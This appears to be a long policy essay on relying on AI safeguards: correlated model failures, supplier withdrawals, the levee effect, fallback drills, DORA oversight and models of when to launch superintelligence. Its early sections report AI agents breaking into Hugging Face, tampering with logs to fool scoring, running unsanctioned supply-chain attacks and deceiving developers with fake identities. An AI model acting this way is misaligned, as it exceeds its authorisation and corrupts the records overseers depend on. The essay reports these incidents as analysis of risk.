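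An AI safeguard could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to keep intruders out of its network. The agent might break into a supplier's computers to check for an attacker, or lock out a doctor whose behaviour looks odd. Either action would serve the hospital's goal, and the hospital might never have thought to forbid it. A defensive agent may also start with many of the passwords and permissions that OpenAI's agents had to steal.

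People may be slow to notice when an AI misbehaves. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Greenblatt adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the scoring program. People who supervise a defensive AI would rely on such records to find out what it had done.

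However, this was far from ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do, and most of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check such claims, since OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation that employs Wijk and Cotra, wants fuller investigations of such incidents to assess whether the developer's planned fixes deal with the cause.

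#### The September simulations

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results in September. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on and that lay outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

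Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in another AISI test, on 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A commentator in SecurityBrief UK pointed out that the attack failed because a human reviewer noticed the bad code and rejected it. A more complacent reviewer might have accepted it.

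OpenAI reports that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions how much this improvement means. In one test, the rate at which the model obeyed improper instructions from other agents on a message board fell from 52% with Sol to 0% with Astra. In realistic work settings, misbehaviour fell only to between a third and a half of its earlier rate. The essay argues that one would expect this difference if OpenAI had trained the model against the failures it already knew about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

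None of these agents was defending anything. In December, AISI reported that two of OpenAI's models had taken over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human or AI was responding to the attack, so this did not test AI defence either. The incidents show that leading models sometimes pursue an assigned goal by means nobody authorised, but not how often a closely monitored defensive AI would do the same.

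Even a low rate of unauthorised action could matter, because a defensive AI works all the time. A hypothetical agent that exceeded its authority in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and performed 1,000 tasks a day, would do so about once every ten days. OpenAI now says that safeguards for models as capable as Astra have to cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by attackers.

### Two safeguards with one weakness

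An obvious remedy for a fallible safeguard is to add another. The hypothetical DNA laboratory could have a second AI check every order that the first one clears. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it helps less the more the two AIs make the same mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI misses 1 dangerous order in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same order 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each AI's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in data that both developers used for training. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, describes this situation with three quantities. The chance that a shared cause defeats both safeguards is c, and q1 and q2 are the chances that each safeguard fails when no shared cause is at work. The chance that both fail is then:

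c + (1 − c) × q1 × q2

Here c is 0.001, while q1 and q2 are each about 0.009. The result is about 11 in 10,000, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of it.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Every AI misses the same order | Chance that at least 1 of 100 dangerous orders gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs, no shared cause | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Two AIs, a tenth of misses shared | 11 in 10,000 | 10.3% |
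| Three AIs, no shared cause | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Three AIs, a tenth of misses shared by all | 10 in 10,000 | 9.5% |

Suppose a laboratory screens its orders with two AIs from different suppliers, and each AI misses 1 dangerous order in 100. The director does not know that both suppliers use the same underlying model, so she assumes the AIs fail independently. If the laboratory receives 100 dangerous orders a year, she will estimate a 1% yearly risk that one gets past both AIs. The shared model makes them more likely to miss the same orders, and the actual risk is about 10%. Testing each AI separately would not reveal her mistake, because each does miss only 1 order in 100. She would have to test them on the same orders and count how often they failed together.

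Buying a third AI with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk. If both developers halved the misses that are not shared, the yearly risk would fall only from 10.3% to 9.7%. Halving the shared misses instead would cut it to 5.6%.

The same problem affects efforts to make AI itself safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours combining several safety techniques because no single one is reliable enough. If five techniques each failed once in 100 cases, and their failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 10 billion cases. If a shared weakness defeated all five once in 1,000 cases, they would fail together ten million times as often.

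These calculations also assume that attackers do not know about the weakness. An attacker who discovers it can use it every time, and then the second safeguard adds nothing. One reason to worry about AI, according to Schneier's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, is its vulnerability to "class breaks", which are attacks that work against every system of the same type.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

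Software engineers have long known that separate teams can make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been unrelated, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 different models, and also found substantial overlap in the failures. Using a variety of models helped, but the failures were still far from independent.

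*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

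A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both for a second opinion would probably not have known how similar they were.

Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

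Taking a vote among models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A DNA supplier could use this by holding an order whenever any model flagged it, but it would then have more false alarms to investigate. If each of 15 models independently flagged 1% of harmless orders (an invented figure), the supplier would hold 14% of them.

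A president who consults several AI forecasters in a crisis would face a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors average out to zero, combining their forecasts cuts the typical error by about 8% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with about 32% when it is 0.2.

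Some of this agreement may arise only because certain wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. On their scale, 0 means that two models share wrong answers no more than expected, and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similarly the models write by checking how well their texts compress together, since texts with the same patterns take less space when compressed together. Shared failure fell as the writing became less alike, from an average of 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the least similar.

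Comparing the meaning of the models' answers did not help here, because the average was about 0.14 both for the pairs closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. Choosing models that write differently might reduce shared failures, but the association was modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected.

The reason two models agree hardly matters for a safeguard. If an attacker disguises an order well enough to fool almost any model, both models will miss it, even if they were trained on different data. Tieman and Markou's correction helps identify what causes shared failures, but it would understate how often two safeguards fail together.

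All of these studies used exam questions, forecasts or programming tasks. Two AIs that screen DNA might share more mistakes than general language models do, because developers have few dangerous sequences to train them on. They might share fewer if the developers deliberately made them work in different ways. Still, these results give no reason to think two AIs are independent merely because different companies sell them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that institutions can fail together because they share infrastructure or ways of making decisions.

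### When someone withdraws the AI

Safeguards also stop working when their users lose access to the AI, even if it has made no mistakes. Three episodes in 2026 differed in who was affected and how much time those people had.

When the US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers had no transition period. They could switch to Anthropic's other models immediately, but these were not equivalent. For someone using Mythos 5 to search for software flaws, this only delayed finding the next one. A company using it to watch for intruders would have needed a substitute within minutes, but might not have trusted a different model until its staff had rewritten the instructions and tested the results.

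The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has developed much more slowly. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models serve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" on 1 September, and that a Pentagon official replied two days later that the designation still stood. Here the customer turned against the supplier, so the Pentagon had more control over the timing than Anthropic's customers had in June. Military users and contractors who depended on Claude did not have that control. Any who waited for the dispute to end before looking for a substitute would still have been waiting six months later.

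In September, after further misbehaviour by its agents, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported this as a pause in training, so it may have mainly affected OpenAI's own researchers. Without tools, a model can still answer questions, but it cannot search a network or install a fix. A defender who relied on an agent for that work would have lost most of the agent's value.

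There is little public evidence of how long users took to switch in any of these cases. Switching speed could matter more than accuracy. As an invented example, suppose an AI misses 1 attack in 1,000, and its supplier withdraws it once in five years, leaving users unprotected for ten days. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the gap lets through more than five times as many as the AI misses over the five years. If users can switch in one day, the gap lets through about half as many as the AI misses.

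The unauthorised actions described earlier may also make withdrawals more likely. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI quarantined the research model that had done most of the damage. The quarantine did not affect outsiders, because none of them used the model. If 1,000 hospitals had relied on it to guard their networks, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving a misbehaving system in place and removing the hospitals' protection. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model, all the hospitals would have needed a substitute on the same day, and other suppliers might not have had enough computing power to serve them.

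### What people build behind a levee

A safeguard can increase the harm from its eventual failure even if nobody withdraws it. When a levee, or raised bank, has kept the land beside a river dry for some years, people build houses there. A flood that then rises over the levee destroys much more than it would have before. Geographers call this the levee effect.

Suppose a river floods once every ten years and destroys the 100 houses on its floodplain, which the owners then rebuild. The average loss is 10 houses a year. A new levee then holds back all but one flood a century. If the town grows to 500 houses, the average loss falls to 5 a year, but the next flood to cross the levee destroys them all at once. If the town grows to 1,500 houses, the average loss rises to 15 a year, more than if it had stayed at 100 houses with no levee.

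The town of 500 may still be better off, since people could use good land for decades. But the size of the largest loss matters more for catastrophic risk than for houses. A country can rebuild after many small disasters, but perhaps not after one that kills a large share of humanity.

AI safeguards could encourage a similar expansion. If AI seemed able to stop every hacker, a water company might connect more of its pumps to the internet and dismiss the staff who could run them by hand. If DNA screening seemed foolproof, governments might let more laboratories work with dangerous pathogens. Neither result is inevitable, just as a town can forbid building on its flood plain. But the people who benefit from expansion may have seen the safeguard work for years without ever seeing what happens when it fails.

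### Cappelen's climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a related argument about efforts to prevent AI from causing disasters. They imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They think safety work on AI may have the same effect, and argue as follows:

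1. AI will eventually fail in a way that directly causes many deaths, which they set at 10,000 or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it happens.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible, and they ask readers which step to reject. They do not apply the reasoning to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

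#### Is failure certain?

A disaster is not certain to happen eventually if its yearly chance falls fast enough. If the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is less than 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving this way, because it always depends on fallible people and equipment. They also think that the last improvements are the hardest, whereas causing damage requires no precision. A dart player who can hit the target may need far more than ten times the skill to hit a bullseye a tenth of the size.

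That is a good reason to expect some risk to remain. But even if the yearly chance of disaster stayed at 0.1% forever, people would have a 50% chance of avoiding one for almost 700 years. A future with a worse disaster centuries from now is not obviously worse than one with a smaller disaster next year. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be confident the benefits in the meantime would outweigh the final catastrophe.

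Delaying a failure makes it worse only if AI keeps becoming more capable in the meantime. If developers stopped at a level of AI they could manage, further safety work would not lead to a larger failure. The three philosophers suggest that development could instead speed up, because AI that seems safe attracts more money. This is another example of the levee effect, and it depends on how people respond to safety.

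#### Would a small disaster prevent a large one?

The argument compares choices by how bad the first disaster would be. This works for the climber because her first fall ends the climb. An AI disaster that killed 10,000 people might not stop anyone from building a more powerful model, and then the world would suffer the larger disaster as well.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and someone can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still the right thing to do. They answer that real cases are less clear, because the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself.

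Much therefore depends on how much people learn from small disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small disaster would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill 100 million. If the small disaster frightened governments into cutting the chance of the later one by 0.01 percentage points, that would save 10,000 lives on average, as many as the small disaster killed. That seems to favour the climbing argument, but the safety work that prevented the small disaster might also reduce the chance of the later one. If it did so by at least as much as the fright would have, preventing the small disaster would save 10,000 lives without leaving the later one more likely.

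People can also learn from failures that kill nobody. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and strengthened its safeguards afterwards. The results have been mixed, since Astra stopped obeying improper messages in OpenAI's test but attacked more often than Sol in AISI's simulations. Even so, it would be strange to want a lesson that kills thousands of people before making full use of incidents like this one.

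#### Safeguards that let danger build up

The climbing argument is stronger against some AI safeguards than others. It applies poorly to software repairs and dismantled warheads, which outlast the AI, and much better to an AI that intercepts attacks while the attackers improve their weapons. Cappelen and colleagues compare such a contest to Superman and Lex Luthor growing stronger together. Superman may usually be ahead, but the longer Luthor takes to gain a temporary advantage, the more damage he can do with it.

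They make an exception for handles fixed to the rock. Handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall, so they may be worth giving her even if she is certain to slip. The water company could have a similar safeguard if it kept enough trained staff to run its pumps by hand. It could then connect the pumps to the internet without risking the whole city's water on the AI that guards them.

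## Ways to find and limit dependence on AI

The water company needs to know which pumps would stop without AI before it can decide how many people to train to run them by hand. It also needs to know how long each pump can stand idle and whether the trained staff can do the job. Hospitals and DNA laboratories can use the same methods, and European law already requires banks to use some of them.

### Tracing each function to the models beneath it

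An institution can find its dependence on AI by listing the functions that must not fail, then asking what each of them needs and what those things need in turn. A list of its AI systems would miss the ones inside other companies' products. The hypothetical DNA laboratory might start with refusing dangerous orders. One company checks the sequences for it and another checks the customers. If both companies use the same AI model, withdrawing that model would stop both checks.

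Financial firms in the European Union already keep some of the records needed to find dependence on AI. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires them to record where each piece of hardware or software is, who owns it and which business functions it supports. The regulation fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology failures in finance.

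A map of dependencies can still leave out important ones. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) describes how banks fared in April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost electricity for about ten hours. The big banks' data centres kept running on backup generators, but many customers still could not pay for anything, because internet connections failed and shops' card terminals lost their connection or ran out of battery. A bank that had mapped only what it needed to keep its app running would have found nothing wrong with its preparations. It would have found its dependence on the phone network if it had mapped what customers needed to buy food.

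Suppliers may also refuse to say which model they use, or change it later without telling anyone. The laboratory can ask for a contract requiring them to name the model and give notice of changes. It can also check for a shared model by sending both suppliers the same difficult test cases and comparing their mistakes.

### The replacement-time test

The map shows what a function uses, but not everything it uses is a dependence. To find the dependences, the institution compares how long the function can safely stop with how long a substitute would take to start working.

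Suppose the laboratory can hold its orders for two days before customers' experiments start to spoil, but would need six months to replace its AI model.

| Step in replacing the model (invented numbers) | Days | Can the laboratory do it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a supplier and agree a contract | 40 | Yes |
| Connect the new model to the ordering system | 30 | Yes |
| Test it on dangerous and harmless sequences | 60 | Yes, but it must repeat some tests after each update |
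| Obtain a regulator's approval | 49 | Yes, if the regulator will approve a standby |
| Switch over and check the first orders | 1 | No |

The laboratory fails the test by 178 days. Signing a contract with a second supplier removes only 40 of those days. If the laboratory completes the first four steps in advance, it can switch in one day and no longer depends on the original model.

The time needed to switch to a backup includes moving the service and checking its data. In February 2025 a storage component failed in TARGET, the system that central banks in the euro area use to settle payments. The operators moved the service to a second site and checked the data thoroughly before restarting. Although the second site was ready, one of the main services was down for about ten hours, according to the European Supervisory Authorities.

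Wrong answers from the AI need a separate calculation, because the laboratory won't know when to start holding orders. If it ships DNA three days after clearing an order, it has three days to discover that the AI has begun to clear dangerous ones. A weekly check with planted test orders could come too late, but a daily check would leave time to stop the parcels, provided the test orders resemble the ones the AI is getting wrong.

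### Switching the AI off on purpose

The replacement time is only an estimate until somebody tests it by making the switch. The video company Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to find and fix whatever breaks. Netflix also practises moving customer traffic out of a whole Amazon region. By its own account, those exercises got it through the earlier DynamoDB failure with little disruption.

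Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, which is much safer than stopping a real engine. But a simulator contains only the connections its designers knew about, so it is better for training people than for finding a hidden dependence. The jamming trial aboard the *Galatea* did find one, because it used a real ship.

These cases show that switching off a real system can expose dependences its users have missed, but not how many a drill leaves undiscovered.

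EU law also requires tests, though not quite of this kind. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, all but the smallest financial firms must test every system that supports a critical function at least once a year. Firms that regulators select must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. To prepare for these attacks, they must identify the technology that supports their critical functions, including anything outsourced. The simulated attacks test whether someone can break in, so a bank could do well in one without learning how long it would take to replace an AI supplier.

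#### A drill for the laboratory

Turning the AI off for a day would teach the laboratory very little unless staff screened real orders by the fallback method instead of holding them until the AI came back. To protect the public during the test, the laboratory could leave the AI running with its results hidden from staff, and let it block any dangerous order they cleared. The laboratory could then also count the dangerous orders staff missed, at least among those the AI can recognise.

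Testing the fallback with the AI still on would not reveal whether the fallback itself depends on the AI, so the laboratory also needs a drill in which it cuts the connection completely. It can keep that drill safe by not sending out any orders until the AI has rechecked them all afterwards.

The drill should last long enough for slow problems to appear. Biologists may keep up with the work for two days but not for two months. A laboratory that can hold orders for only two days cannot safely run a drill that long, but it could run the fallback alongside the AI for several weeks and hide the AI's verdicts from the staff.

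Drills also answer the objection that fallbacks decay when nobody uses them. Suppose hidden faults appear in a fallback at a steady rate f a year, and a drill every T years finds and repairs them. The average share of the time that the fallback is broken is then:

1 − (1 − e^(−fT))/(fT)

For short intervals this is roughly fT/2, because a fault exists, on average, for half the interval before a drill finds it. If f is 0.2 (an invented figure), the fallback is broken 2.5% of the time with drills every three months, 9% with yearly drills and 37% with drills every five years. These percentages are the laboratory's best case, because the formula assumes that each drill finds every fault.

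### Choosing a fallback

A second AI, a simpler automated system and trained people fail in different ways.

| Fallback for screening DNA | What it does well | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI from a second supplier | Screens every order and may recognise redesigned sequences | Misses the same orders as the first AI, or becomes unavailable at the same time |
| Database search on the laboratory's own computers | Works quickly without an outside AI service | Misses sequences that resemble nothing in the database |
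| Trained biologists | Investigate strange orders and question customers | Work slowly and lose skill without practice |

Of these options, only the second AI could replace the first without slowing the laboratory down. It is a good remedy if one supplier has an outage or goes out of business, but a weak defence against a clever attacker, because models tend to share mistakes, or against a government order that covers every advanced model.

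The laboratory may not need a full replacement for the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that it receives 1,000 orders a day, and 900 are exact repeats of orders it has already screened for the same customers. A simple program can match those against its records. If the biologists can examine 40 of the remaining 100, the laboratory can fill 94% of its orders without AI while the other 60 a day wait. This partial service would relieve much of the pressure to reopen without any screening, although repeats of any dangerous order that the AI had wrongly cleared would get through again.

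Some companies run several live copies of a service instead of keeping an idle backup. Form3, a British payments company, says it runs its service on several cloud providers at once so that payments continue when one has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Each copy is used daily, so its faults are likely to show before an emergency. A mistake in Form3's own software could still affect every copy, and the company's description of its system is not a test result.

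The laboratory could split its orders between two AIs in the same way. It would then know that both worked, although this would do nothing for its biologists' skills.

A fallback may also depend on the AI it is meant to replace. Biologists might consult a chatbot built on the same model, or the old database might get its updates from the AI. The laboratory therefore has to map its fallback as carefully as the original function. It also has to block access to the AI during the drill, in case staff use it anyway, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did.

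### Using AI to build a safeguard instead of running it

Some protections need AI only during design. Formally verified software, for example, comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. An AI could write the program and the proof. A much smaller program, called a proof checker, would then confirm each step, so users would not have to trust the AI's work. The finished program would keep running if the AI disappeared.

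A proof that a program meets its specification covers only what is in the specification. If the specification for a hospital's network omits the rule that visitors may not read patients' records, a verified program could still let visitors read them. Someone also has to write a new proof whenever the program changes. Verification is therefore better suited to small, stable components, such as the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart, than to software that changes every week.

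Ventilation works against pathogens that nobody has identified, because a filter does not need to recognise what it removes. An AI could model how air moves through a school and suggest where to put the filters. In the Wells–Riley model, a standard way to estimate airborne infection, a person's chance of catching a disease in a shared room is:

1 − e^(−k/Q)

Here Q is the flow of clean air, and k combines how infectious the others are, how fast the person breathes and how long they stay. If the chance of infection is 20% (an invented figure), doubling the flow reduces it to about 11%. The fans need electricity and the filters need replacing, but neither requires AI unless the school buys a control system that uses it.

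AI can help dismantle warheads, develop vaccines and repair software without being needed once the work is done. Live monitoring requires continuing judgment, because the monitor has to assess events that its designers could not foresee. A network defender has to decide whether an unusual login is an attack, and a missile-warning officer has to decide whether a signal is a real launch. People can use AI to design better sensors, but they still depend on it if only AI can interpret the readings.

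A useful middle course is to have an AI study thousands of possible disguises for a toxin and write fixed rules that ordinary software applies to each order, much as AI-generated test cases helped developers repair screening software in 2025. If the AI stops, the rules still work, though they go out of date as attackers find new disguises. If the rules stayed good enough for nine months and replacing the model took six, the laboratory would pass the replacement-time test without a standby model. It would have to keep testing the old rules against new disguises to know how much time it had.

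### Who pays for the fallback

Managers may object that all this costs a great deal and usually goes unused. Sometimes they are right. Suppose a tested standby costs the laboratory £200,000 a year, and closing for the 178 days would cost it £50,000 a day, or £8.9 million. The standby pays for itself if the chance of losing the AI is above about 2.2% a year. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is £89,000 a year and the laboratory saves money by doing without. (All these numbers are invented.)

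That calculation counts only the laboratory's own losses, but shipping a dangerous order would mostly harm other people. A laboratory that shipped orders unchecked during an outage would also avoid the cost of closing, so it would have even less reason to buy a standby. A rule that orders must wait when screening fails, like the new American rule for benchtop synthesisers, protects the public and gives the laboratory a reason to prepare for outages.

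Institutions can share some of the expense. DORA allows several firms that use the same supplier to carry out a simulated attack on it together, led by one of them. Laboratories could similarly share a team that tests standby models. Sharing the standby itself is riskier, because they would all need it at the same time if their common supplier had an outage.

### What financial regulators require

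Under DORA, which began to apply in January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical to the whole sector, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The authorities named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and can now oversee them directly.

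This makes shared dependence easier to find, because someone with all the registers can see that hundreds of banks use the same company, while each bank can see only its own contracts.

Direct oversight may still have limited force. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) raises the question of how far EU regulators can control American cloud companies through the European subsidiaries on the list. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* gives a figure of about 30 supervisors to examine some of the world's largest technology companies.

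The results so far are encouraging but hard to interpret. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and 29% began with a failure at a third party. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms detected and contained problems quickly. They also caution that firms reported in different ways, and there is no earlier year under the same rules for comparison. The two large failures they describe in detail each lasted about ten hours, so they provide little evidence of how a bank would manage for six months without a supplier.

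Britain has a separate system under its financial services law (*Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties*). The Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. In July 2026 it designated companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. In November, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more, including Form3. Regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for managing risks from their own suppliers.

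Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, though Google and Microsoft supply such models as well as cloud computing. AI developers will probably be added. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that in December 2026 the official who directs joint oversight under DORA said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but gave no date. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the government designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector relies on most. The committee welcomed the first four designations and said that specific AI firms might also need to be designated, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

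Designating an AI company would let regulators examine how it prepares for outages, but it would not give a bank a substitute for the company's model. The hypothetical DNA laboratory and the water company could use the same methods, but DORA and the British regime cover only finance and would not require them to.

The British rules also took years to arrive. HM Treasury (2024) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching the risk since 2017 and warned in 2021 that reliance on a few providers could endanger financial stability. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and oversight of the first four suppliers began three years later. Project Glasswing, by comparison, roughly quadrupled its number of partners in two months.

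## What the dispute changes in debates about catastrophic risk

Financial regulators now ask how a bank would manage without its technology suppliers. Anyone who wants superintelligence soon, as protection against other dangers, likewise has to explain how the world would manage if it lost that protection. Binder's timing model leaves this question out by assuming that nothing can go wrong after a successful launch.

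### A timing model in which protection can fail

Suppose instead that the world faces a residual risk of c a year after the launch. A catastrophe is then bound to happen eventually, so it makes more sense to compare launch dates by the chance of safely reaching some distant year, H:

S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − r(t)) × e^(−c(H − t))

Waiting still gains g × r a year, because safety research keeps lowering the transition risk. But it costs only (b − c) × (1 − r), because launching now exchanges one yearly risk for another instead of ending it. The best moment to launch comes when the two match:

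r = (b − c)/(g + b − c)

The choice of H makes no difference, as long as H is later than the launch. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with a background risk of 1% a year and a transition risk that starts at 10% and falls at a rate of 10% a year.

| Residual risk a year (invented numbers) | Launch when the transition risk reaches | Best launch date | Chance of reaching year 100 |
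|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | after 1 year | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | after 2 years | 82% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | after 7 years | 56% |
| 0.9% | 1.0% | after 23 years | 39% |
| 1% or more | no level above zero | never | 37% |

If c is as large as b, people might still want to launch superintelligence for the medicine or wealth it could bring, but they could no longer argue that it would protect them from other technologies.

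The result changes little under Bostrom's rule, which maximises years of life instead of the chance of reaching a particular year. When c is 0.5%, his rule gives a best launch time of about 8 years from now instead of 7.

The last column matters more than the launch dates. If c is 0.5%, a decision-maker who ignores it launches after 1 year instead of 7, which lowers the chance of reaching year 100 by less than a percentage point. Cutting c from 0.5% to 0.1% raises that chance by 26 points. On these numbers, it would be more useful to debate what happens when the safeguards stop than to debate the launch date.

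#### How dependence hides the residual risk

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world's AI safeguards have a 5% chance of a serious outage each year. If people have a working fallback, an outage leads to catastrophe 2% of the time, so c is 0.1%. If they have no working fallback, an outage leads to catastrophe 20% of the time, so c is 1%.

Leaders who wrongly believe in the fallback would launch after 2 years and expect an 82% chance of reaching year 100. Their actual chance would be 34%, slightly lower than if they never launched. They would be slow to discover their mistake, because they would have a 60% chance of seeing no outage in the first ten years.

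Supporters of an early launch can reasonably reply that a superintelligence with the right goals could trace the world's dependences, design fallbacks and organise drills far better than people can. If it did, and people could confirm the results by working without it for a while, c might be very small. A successful launch would then have to deliver these fallbacks, and people would need to check that they exist rather than rely on the model's assumption that they do.

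The same scrutiny applies to the background risk, b. It may also be larger than it looks, because people already depend on satellites and cloud services in ways they have not recognised. A higher b favours launching sooner.

An underestimate of c also makes other people's launches more dangerous. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder describes a "risk compensation effect", in which sharing a safety technique can increase the danger to humanity. The government in the earlier example faces a 1% yearly risk of its own destruction and accepts a transition risk of up to 9.1%. If someone publishes a technique that cuts the transition risk from 15% to 8%, the government launches, although everyone else, with a background risk of 0.2%, would want it to wait until the transition risk fell to 2.0%. If the government had known that its residual risk would be 0.5%, it would have waited until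 the transition risk fell to 4.8%.

### Speeding up the defences

A government that cannot choose the launch date may still influence which technologies arrive before then. Bostrom's idea of differential technological development is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it. According to Big Think, the order matters because a defence should ideally arrive before the attack it is meant to stop.

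Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a version that he calls d/acc. The d stands for defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technologies that favour the defender without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that defence under central control is dangerous because the risk often comes from the centre. His examples include government funding of research that makes viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic's origin remains disputed, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that governments make serious mistakes.

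Buterin illustrates his proposal with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time, people update their pocket air testers to detect the new virus, and clinics expect to make a vaccine from open instructions within weeks. An AI assistant running on each person's own device recommends the safest restaurants. The outbreak fades within two months, mostly because buildings already filter their air heavily and enough people wear masks or stay at home when a test is positive.

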